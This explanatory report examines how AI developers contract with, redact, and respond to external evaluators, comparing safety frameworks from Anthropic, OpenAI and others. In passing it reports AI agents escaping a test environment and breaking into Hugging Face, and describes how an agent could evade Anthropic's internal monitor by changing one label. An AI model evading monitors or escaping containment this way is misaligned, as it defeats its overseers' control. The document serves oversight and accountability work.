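# How AI developers handle and record disagreement with their external evaluators

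## External evaluators and the kinds of disagreement they have with developers

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 after Apollo Research, an external evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of it. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models, review its methods or examine its safety practices. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, invite them to look for severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or deceive the people who oversee it. When an evaluator objects, the developer has to decide how to respond and how much of the exchange to record.

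### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR is funded mainly by donations and reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models. It also declines donations from people who work at those companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute supports METR, which also earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office.

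Apollo Research specialises in evaluating models for scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. It began under a charitable sponsor, but in January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Investors have funded a product arm that builds monitoring tools for AI agents, while philanthropy still funds part of the research and governance work. Apollo wants to sell the tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, which could well include the developers it evaluates. As a safeguard, it has reserved a board seat for a director independent of both the company and its funders, and it will add a second if the board grows.

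SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, wrote a test of virology skills that OpenAI counts among the outside evaluations of its models. Redwood Research, also a non-profit, studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to compensate every outside assessor with money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. OpenAI did not name those that accepted.

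The British and American governments each run a testing institute. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It also reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had started reporting informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. If CAISSI objects to a model and publishes nothing, nobody outside the government and the company will know.

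Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is probably a bigger worry than their funding. Whoever pays the evaluator, the developer controls access and can give less of it next time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. METR's refusal of company money removes one reason to soften a finding, but the need to keep access remains another.

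### Four kinds of engagement

Most often, evaluators test the model itself. The developer gives them remote access, often to a snapshot (a version saved during training that may differ from the one released), and they apply their own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Groups working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without its safeguards, to measure what it could do without them. Several other groups could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also asks subject experts to try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice. An evaluator that has tested the model can support an objection with results, but those results may not apply to the released version.

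In a methodology review, external evaluators examine how the developer ran its tests but run none themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reviewers typically ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, and whether a hacking exercise rewards real attack skills or puzzle-solving. OpenAI chose this format for gpt-oss, a release whose weights anyone can download and retrain, because few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated the experiments. The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review will miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Finding those errors requires replication, in which outsiders run the developer's tests again.

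A review of a risk report covers more. The report is a developer's written argument about the overall risk of its models, and the reviewer follows the reasoning from the test results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults to look for, including treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, setting aside contrary findings and underestimating attackers. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its own models is an early example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's review among the first to reach even the lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance. A reviewer who relies on documents learns how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

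Embedded assessment addresses that weakness by giving outsiders employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first such assessment, in March 2026, when a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labeled as coming from one Anthropic tool, Claude Code. An agent could remove that label and avoid monitoring by changing one setting. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote test would probably have missed it.

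In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The visit grew from two days to six as the evaluators asked how OpenAI had compiled its data and requested fuller transcripts. But they could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more embedded assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has also promised a permanent arrangement.

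### The documents in which disagreement surfaces

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or release a model. The developer writes it before any particular dispute arises, so it is the place to look for who has the final say. The main examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

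Developers publish a system card with a model to report how they tested it and why they released it. In the card, the developer usually summarizes the evaluator's findings, and sometimes hardly reports them at all. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found some cards that mention outside evaluators only in general terms and others that do not name them. An evaluator may also publish its own report if its contract allows.

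Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report is to cover all its publicly available models and some that only its staff use, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic can release a model without waiting for the next report, so an outside reviewer who disagrees with a report may be objecting to models that people have been using for months. By then, the question is whether to restrict or withdraw a model.

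### What they disagree about

Suppose a developer claims that its new model could not meaningfully help a novice make a dangerous virus. An evaluator could dispute the evidence, saying that the developer ran too few tests or didn't try hard enough to get the model to perform. It could accept the tests but dispute the conclusion, because a model that does badly on a written test might still be useful in the lab. It could dispute the action, advising the company not to release the model, or to wait until a filter is in place. It could also dispute what gets published, if the developer wants to cut the paragraph describing these disagreements.

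These kinds of disagreement are worth distinguishing because an evaluator often agrees with the developer on one question and disagrees on another. An evaluator can think a conclusion is true but the evidence for it is weak. It can also share the developer's estimate of the risk but disagree about release, because that decision also depends on the benefits, on which a specialist in virology or deception has no special authority. This is the best argument for leaving the release decision with the developer. It is a much weaker answer to an objection about the evidence, which the evaluator may well be better able to judge.

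Disputes about publication differ from the others because they determine whether the others become public. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic asks the reviewers of its risk reports to say whether its redactions (passages removed before publication) are reasonable, and whether any are relevant to the reviewer's disagreements.

Below, a "negative recommendation" means advice not to release a model, advice to change something before continuing, or a finding that a safety claim lacks support. An objection only to the wording of a system card does not count.

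### How a developer can respond

Five responses are open to a developer that receives an objection:

1. It can accept the objection and do what the evaluator advised.
2. It can accept part of it, for instance by running the extra test but keeping the release date.
3. It can reject the objection and give reasons. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of its reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had declined the rest.
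4. It can change the model so that the objection no longer applies.
5. It can say nothing.

Changing the model is the hardest response to judge from outside. It may be the best possible outcome if it removes the fault the evaluator found. But the evaluator's results describe the old version, and unless somebody tests the new one in the same way, outsiders have only the developer's word that the fault is gone.

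When a system card doesn't mention an objection, a reader who sees only the card also cannot tell whether the developer quietly fixed the problem, judged it trivial, or ignored it. The reader cannot even tell that there was an objection.

A developer overrules an evaluator when it goes ahead despite a negative recommendation without resolving the concerns behind it, whether or not it explains why. A developer that fixes the model first has not overruled the evaluator, provided the fix works.

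### How far the advice binds

As of December 2026, an external evaluator's advice does not bind the developer. The developers' frameworks leave even the decision to consult one largely to the company. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI as doing so "when available and feasible". Anthropic does require itself to get an outside review in some circumstances, chiefly when a risk report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It says it wants reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public" and of its staff. But reviewers have no vote on the final decision, which is ordinarily made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy. Where Anthropic requires further approval, it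 comes from the company's own oversight bodies.

Two sets of government rules now require some AI developers to undergo outside testing or audits, but neither gives the evaluator a veto over release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now campaigns for independent audits, said in January that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts" (Fortune, *former openai policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*, 2026), but that is no longer quite true. Charnock and colleagues point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and to an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

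The American federal arrangement is weaker. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish.

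### What makes a decision auditable

Because a developer may lawfully disregard an evaluator's advice, it matters whether anyone can check afterwards how the developer handled it. A decision about an objection is auditable if a later reader can establish what the evaluator advised, which version of the model the advice concerned, who made the decision and why, and what happened next.

Without the evaluator's original advice, a reader has only the developer's paraphrase. Without the model version, a reader may assume that a warning or clean result from an early snapshot applies to the finished product. A record that names only "the company" as the decision-maker doesn't identify anyone who can answer questions. Reasons written at the time are more useful than reasons supplied after an accident, and a promise to fix something means little until someone records whether the developer made the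 fix and whether it worked.

This notion is more modest than the audit Brundage and colleagues propose, in which independent experts with deep access verify a developer's safety claims. Whether a decision is auditable is also separate from whether it was a good one. How much a later reader can reconstruct depends on what that reader is allowed to see. Anthropic has committed to showing the complete text of each risk report to at least 200 employees and publishing a redacted version, so its staff and board may be able to reconstruct a decision that the public cannot.

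## The contract terms that decide what an evaluator may examine and publish

The contract that a developer and an evaluator sign before testing starts strongly affects what readers can later see. Outsiders seldom see the contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke, and warn that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out of it. The sample clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator that signs them needs permission to disclose them. METR now prints a summary of its redaction terms at the top of its reports, so readers can compare a few real arrangements.

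### Scope, access and time

The scope is the set of questions the evaluator has agreed to answer. Limiting it protects the developer from an open-ended search of its business and stops a small team from taking on more than it can finish. But an evaluator can hardly object to something it never looked at. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had seven questions to answer about how OpenAI's AI agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the engagement left out: earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that OpenAI also defined the period that counted as the incident, 7 to 13 July. Because the repairs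 were out of scope, the report would look the same whether or not the investigators had serious doubts about them.

Access determines how well the evaluator can answer the questions that remain. Developers have good reason to limit it, because knowing the settings that confine an AI agent can help someone get around them. But an evaluator who suspects a fault and can't check it has to leave it out or report it as a suspicion, which the developer can easily dismiss. At OpenAI, the investigators had over a thousand unredacted transcripts but no access to the model itself.

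Charnock and colleagues propose requiring developers to give an evaluator a specific reason when they refuse its request for more access. The reason would give the evaluator something definite to report, though it wouldn't settle who was right about the request. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that the team has six members, with company hardware and office space.

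A deadline protects the launch date and limits the time staff spend answering questions. It also favours findings the evaluator expected. If a strange result turns up just before the deadline, nobody has time to rerun the test, and a careful evaluator may drop the result because it can't yet defend it. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting a review run until the evaluator has completed agreed tests, up to a maximum length. OpenAI showed some of this flexibility when it extended the Hugging Face investigation.

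### Confidentiality

Developers often have sound reasons for secrecy. Anthropic points out that some of the information behind its safety work would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A report that explained exactly how to get past a monitoring system would be dangerous until someone fixed the system. Charnock and colleagues note that a court may be able to demand internal documents once a company has shared them, which gives the company a legal reason not to share them at all. Without confidentiality terms, evaluators would probably see much less.

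Evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions that would lose their value if a developer trained a model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a privacy problem as an overlap between the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and the information that the evaluator needs. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something that the evaluator wants to keep private. A dispute about evidence will often involve a privacy problem, because the transcript that best supports an objection may also reveal how the developer's systems work.

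OpenAI's sample clauses define confidential information broadly, to cover unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced by using them. "Unreleased" models include any snapshot that the public still can't use on the date the evaluator proposes to publish.

Suppose an evaluator tests a snapshot in May, finds that it deceives its users and advises OpenAI to delay the release. OpenAI retrains the model and releases a different version in June. The May results remain confidential because OpenAI never released the May snapshot, but an outsider would need those results to judge whether the retraining had fixed the fault.

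Another sample clause is looser. It ends confidentiality for most information after two years, except trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of the model. An evaluator working under that clause could repeat its May test in June and publish the outcome. This protects evaluators, but it works badly for tests that require a model without its safeguards or access to its private reasoning. Two years is also a long wait in this industry, since few people would still be using the model by then.

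### Review before publication

A developer that reads a draft can catch errors and stop leaks. OpenAI's sample clauses go further and require the company's written approval before the evaluator publishes or discloses anything. In practice, OpenAI does give approval. METR's report on GPT-5 came out after OpenAI reviewed it. Reports by the security firm Irregular on the same model and by Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1, also came out.

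The published clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and lists no grounds for refusal. A two-week wait could delay a warning until after the model's release. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI softened METR's findings on GPT-5, but readers can't tell from an approved report whether the developer corrected a number or persuaded the evaluator to remove a paragraph.

METR negotiated different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they received a draft a week before publication as a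 courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A company could therefore withhold the evidence for a criticism but not rewrite the criticism itself. METR calls this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

The terms of the Hugging Face investigation gave the developer more influence over the text. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It also commented on the draft, and Wijk and colleagues changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Corrections of fact are easier to defend than changes of emphasis because they have a right answer. If an author moves a criticism from the summary to an appendix, a statement about redactions won't reveal the change, because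 nothing was removed.

In their favour, the investigators disclosed these edits and published unflattering findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong nevertheless criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

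### Redaction

A developer with the right to redact "any non-public information" can remove nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company, without having to argue that a passage is dangerous or even valuable to a competitor. The evaluator's right to tell readers that something is missing, and whether it matters, limits the damage.

In the Hugging Face report, the investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each gap. A statement at the top told readers that, in the investigators' judgment, OpenAI had removed nothing important that the text did not describe. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had a similarly wide right to redact when METR reviewed its August risk report, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended significantly on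 the removed material.

These statements about redactions depend on the evaluator's judgment of what is important. In the four-company pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it concedes was subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note the removals. Each detail may have mattered little alone, but a reader trying to decide between METR and a company that disagrees with it would want as many of them as possible.

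Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators who went to OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that the public should see the evidence itself (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She says researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and can't develop safety standards by relying on judgments whose basis is hidden. This seems right for disputes about evidence, because when two expert groups disagree and publish only their conclusions, everyone else has to judge them by reputation. It is less persuasive for the details of an unfixed security hole, where publication could cause the harm the evaluator was trying to prevent.

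### Exit clauses

An exit clause lets the developer stop publication altogether. In the version that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the developer can block the findings, but the public still learns that the assessment took place, what it was for and when it happened, and can ask why no report followed.

METR's pilot let companies withdraw more completely. Any participant could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. If ten companies had joined such a study and the three with the most alarming private reports had left, the public would have read about seven fairly careful companies and might have taken them for the whole industry.

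The argument for an exit clause is that these assessments are mostly voluntary. A company that can't predict the findings may refuse to start without a way out, and then outsiders learn nothing and its own staff lose the benefit of the criticism. METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of four large developers, including the models' raw reasoning, and might not have done so on stricter terms. But a developer has most reason to use the clause when the findings are bad, so the reports that do come out will tend to be favourable. The clause can also influence a report without being invoked, because an evaluator that has spent months on a study will find it harder to argue over a paragraph when the company can still walk away.

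The terms were reasonable for a first trial, and METR acknowledged their drawback by telling readers that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." An exit clause is much harder to justify in a permanent arrangement, particularly for companies that now cite outside evaluation as a reason to trust them. Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers cannot block publication. Anthropic appears to have accepted this in its new arrangement with METR, since Akinai reports that the company has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

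### Proposed minimum terms

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should have full editorial control over their reports and disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They should have no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and accept no payment or other reward that depends on the result.

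Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limits on what a developer may redact. Charnock and colleagues report four permitted categories:

- information that is sensitive for security
- legally privileged material
- commercially sensitive information
- information that a third party gave the company in confidence

A developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This is a considerable improvement on a right to redact anything non-public, which Anthropic still had in the review METR published in November.

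The proposal's weak point is its third category, commercially sensitive information. A finding that a model deceives its customers would hurt sales, so it is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense. The proposal works only if the term means something like trade secrets and the developer isn't the sole judge of what qualifies. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, which would also tell readers whether any redaction affected its conclusions. They suggest that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements next to the findings, a small addition that would make many later disputes much easier to follow.

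They also want the contract to preserve any whistleblowing rights the law gives evaluators and to include a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Evaluators who fear a lawsuit may narrow their report before the developer asks for any changes.

So far, these terms mostly depend on what each company is willing to sign. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

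### Independence

An evaluator with the right to publish a criticism may still choose not to. METR acknowledges, with unusual frankness, that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and how often it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions. These choices are understandable, but readers of the report could not have detected them if METR had not disclosed them.

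An evaluator can sometimes criticize a developer publicly and keep its access to the developer's models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access later in the year. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on LessWrong, therefore goes too far in describing evaluators as subordinates of the developers because they need access to the models. Still, we can't infer much from one published criticism about how many others evaluators have softened or dropped.

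Financial ties are the more familiar threat. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the operational requirement is hard to meet, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't choose the auditor that asks for the least. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews. But few qualified people are available, so rotation might mean replacing someone who understands a company's systems with someone who needs weeks to learn them.

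A developer that commissions reviews one at a time can also choose to request them only when it expects good results. Every published review could then be honest while the collection as a whole was misleading. A fixed schedule would help, as would an agreement that certain events, such as a serious incident or a large jump in capability, trigger a new review. But often only the developer knows that such an event has occurred. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer continuous access, which gives the developer less control over what evaluators see. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the evaluators' findings.

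## Who decides when an evaluator objects, according to the safety frameworks

A contract can let an evaluator object without requiring anyone at the company to read the objection. The company's safety framework governs who must read it and who may reject it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether to reject an objection. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI either leave the decision to their own managers or don't make clear who makes it. None of the seven frameworks appears to require the company to answer the evaluator in writing.

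Companies often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the procedure described below is from the July version. The other six companies' procedures date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

### Anthropic's procedure for a risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out how a risk report gets from first draft to approval. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. The company then asks its staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and it "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties". Suppose a biologist outside the company thinks that Anthropic's tests of a model's knowledge of pathogens were too easy. If the company invites her to comment,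 she can object at this stage.

The draft goes next to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), together with the staff's comments and "any available external feedback", so both should see the biologist's criticism. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or release models. They can order another test or approve the report as it stands. The policy doesn't require them to reply to her or to record why they disagreed.

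Once they have approved the report, they must promptly send it, along with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an Anthropic oversight body separate from the board. They are not required to send the biologist's comments, so the directors will learn of them only if the report mentions them or somebody chooses to pass them on.

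A risk report must present the evidence about each model's capabilities, including evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and any other considerations material to the analysis. An evaluator's own test results fit that description more easily than a complaint about somebody else's test, so they would be more likely to be included.

The published report gives the company's reasons for going ahead, but Anthropic can leave out that anyone argued against them. An outsider whom Anthropic appoints to formally review the report is in a stronger position, because the company asks these reviewers to publish their disagreements.

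### When the board and the trust must approve

The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve Anthropic's risk report in one situation, when "marginal risk analysis" plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own models add relatively little danger, given the dangers that other companies' systems pose anyway.

The extra approval makes sense, because a company can use this argument however dangerous its models become, as long as its competitors' models are about as dangerous. But the rule leaves much to judgment. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies only "partly" on the comparison, the chief executive and RSO can still approve the report by themselves, though it must describe the comparison, including what Anthropic knows about competitors' safeguards. Anthropic doesn't define "major", and the RSO makes judgment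 calls on how to interpret the policy, so the RSO has a say in whether the two of them need further approval.

The rule also has an odd consequence for evaluators. Suppose one tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to release. The two executives need the consent of the board and the LTBT if they concede the danger and reply that rival models are no safer, but not if they reject the evaluator's estimate of the danger. They can therefore settle an outright disagreement about the facts on their own, even though a second opinion would be most useful there.

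### Objections to a single release

Anthropic can release a model between risk reports. If an evaluator tests a snapshot two weeks before launch and advises against releasing the model, the policy does not specify who must receive that advice. It would presumably go to the RSO, who approves "relevant" releases on the basis of the company's risk assessments. When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. But the policy's steps for gathering feedback and notifying the board apply only to risk reports, not to these shorter analyses.

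Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and crossing it is one of the conditions that make an external review compulsory. An evaluator may disagree. On 5 November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Five days later Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A system card dated the day before the announcement had placed its newest model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card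 concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. The difference matters to evaluators because the compulsory review depends on Anthropic concluding that a particular model has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the November announcement triggers one.

### What changed between versions 2.2 and 3.4

The board and the LTBT used to have a clearer right to hear about outside criticism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, applied when the chief executive and RSO decided to deploy a model. It required them to send both bodies the decision, the report behind it, "internal feedback, and any external feedback" before "moving forward". Under version 3.4, they send "the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback" after approving the report. Anthropic made this change in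 version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite.

The new wording no longer guarantees that an evaluator's warning, if the executives reject it, will reach two other groups of people while there is still time to intervene. Under the old wording, executives who withheld such a warning broke the policy, and an outside reviewer might have caught them, because Anthropic commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. Version 3.4 does not require executives to pass the warning on, so a reviewer would not check whether they had.

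The directors do not necessarily see less now, because the policy still allows executives to forward every comment they receive. The LTBT also receives regular briefings. Since April, it can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). If the trust uses these powers, it could learn more than it did from forwarded comments.

The old promise was also weaker than it sounds. It covered "any" external feedback but did not guarantee that there would be some. Under version 2.2, Anthropic generally collected outside comments on its reports to improve its methods for next time, though for high-stakes questions it would "likely" ask before deciding. The board and the LTBT would see a warning before deployment, but the procedure gave neither a vote on whether to deploy.

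Version 3.4 is an improvement in one respect, because outside criticism is more likely than before to reach the people who decide. Anthropic now usually asks outsiders for comments before the decision, and the chief executive and RSO must receive those comments. However, the criticism is now less certain to reach the people who oversee the decision-makers.

The two versions also apply to different documents. Under version 2.2, a report argued that a particular model fell short of a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards were good enough, so it made sense to notify the board before deployment. Risk reports mostly concern models already in use. That probably explains the change in timing, but it doesn't explain why external feedback is no longer on the list.

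The omission may well have been an accident of redrafting. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 partly as a way to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making", and removing the overseers' right to see outside criticism does the opposite. The omission was also easy to miss, because Anthropic's policy page has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0.

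A smaller change affects criticism from inside the company. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on a risk report, while version 3.4 requires "comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people who work closely with the report's writers. The change matters to outsiders because their objections have a better chance if someone inside the company who did not write the draft can take them up. The wording probably changed in version 3.1, since the changelog entry for that version mentions how the company uses internal feedback. But on its policy page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates, neither about feedback, plus edits for style and clarity.

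An evaluator who disputes the evidence is probably affected more by a broader change in the policy than by who gets a copy. Version 2.2 required Anthropic either to show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold or to treat it as having crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. An evaluator could therefore change what the executives had to do by persuading them that their evidence was weak. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

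Anthropic now says it cannot commit to such measures without considering what its competitors do. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Otherwise, its executives weigh the risks against the benefits, and thin evidence is one of several considerations.

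### OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and board committee

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes and grades the frameworks of twelve developers. It was written for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. One of these frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, divides the work among three bodies.

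OpenAI's staff compile the test results into one report and describe the planned protections in another. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that also reviews "all other relevant materials". An external evaluator's findings would most naturally reach the SAG as part of this material. The SAG judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and how much risk would remain with the protections in place, then recommends next steps to OpenAI's leadership.

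The leadership is "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and it can decide without the SAG's participation. An outside warning may therefore have no effect if the staff leave it out of the file, the SAG finds it unconvincing, or the leadership overrules the SAG or does not consult it. A group of specialists can reasonably reject a weak objection, but bypassing the group is harder to defend, except in an emergency such as the need to withdraw a model overnight.

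The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. It has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy gives its board no comparable power, though a company's directors can usually overrule or replace its chief executive.

OpenAI's committee has to know there is something to review, and a general view of the company's processes may not reveal that an evaluator advised against a particular release. OpenAI's directors can reverse the decision but may have to ask for the documents, while Anthropic's directors receive a package of documents automatically but usually have no vote. An evaluator would be better off if the documents went automatically to people who could reverse the decision.

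OpenAI also promised to publish information about major deployments, including the scope of its testing, the results, its reasoning and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". An objection that the leadership overruled was, almost by definition, not decisive, so OpenAI could leave it out and still keep this promise.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind has become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* named three internal councils, so an evaluator could have asked whether one of them had rejected its advice. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", as Stelling and colleagues found. The company also treats outside input on its safeguards as optional and purely advisory.

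Amazon describes a clearer procedure, but it applies only when an evaluation shows that a model exceeds one of Amazon's danger thresholds. The team that ran the evaluation must then report this to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. An evaluator could cite this rule after an alarming result, but not to object that the tests were too easy to produce one, because there would be no score above the threshold to report.

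Microsoft assigns authority over risks to designated senior executives, so an outsider at least knows what kind of person answers for the decision. It also subjects the framework to independent internal audit. An auditor could usefully review an overruled objection, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedure.

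At Meta, a leadership team is involved in the decision, and outside experts take part "where relevant". Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, so a biologist who objected would have to show both that the model could help with an attack and that the attacker could not carry it out by other means.

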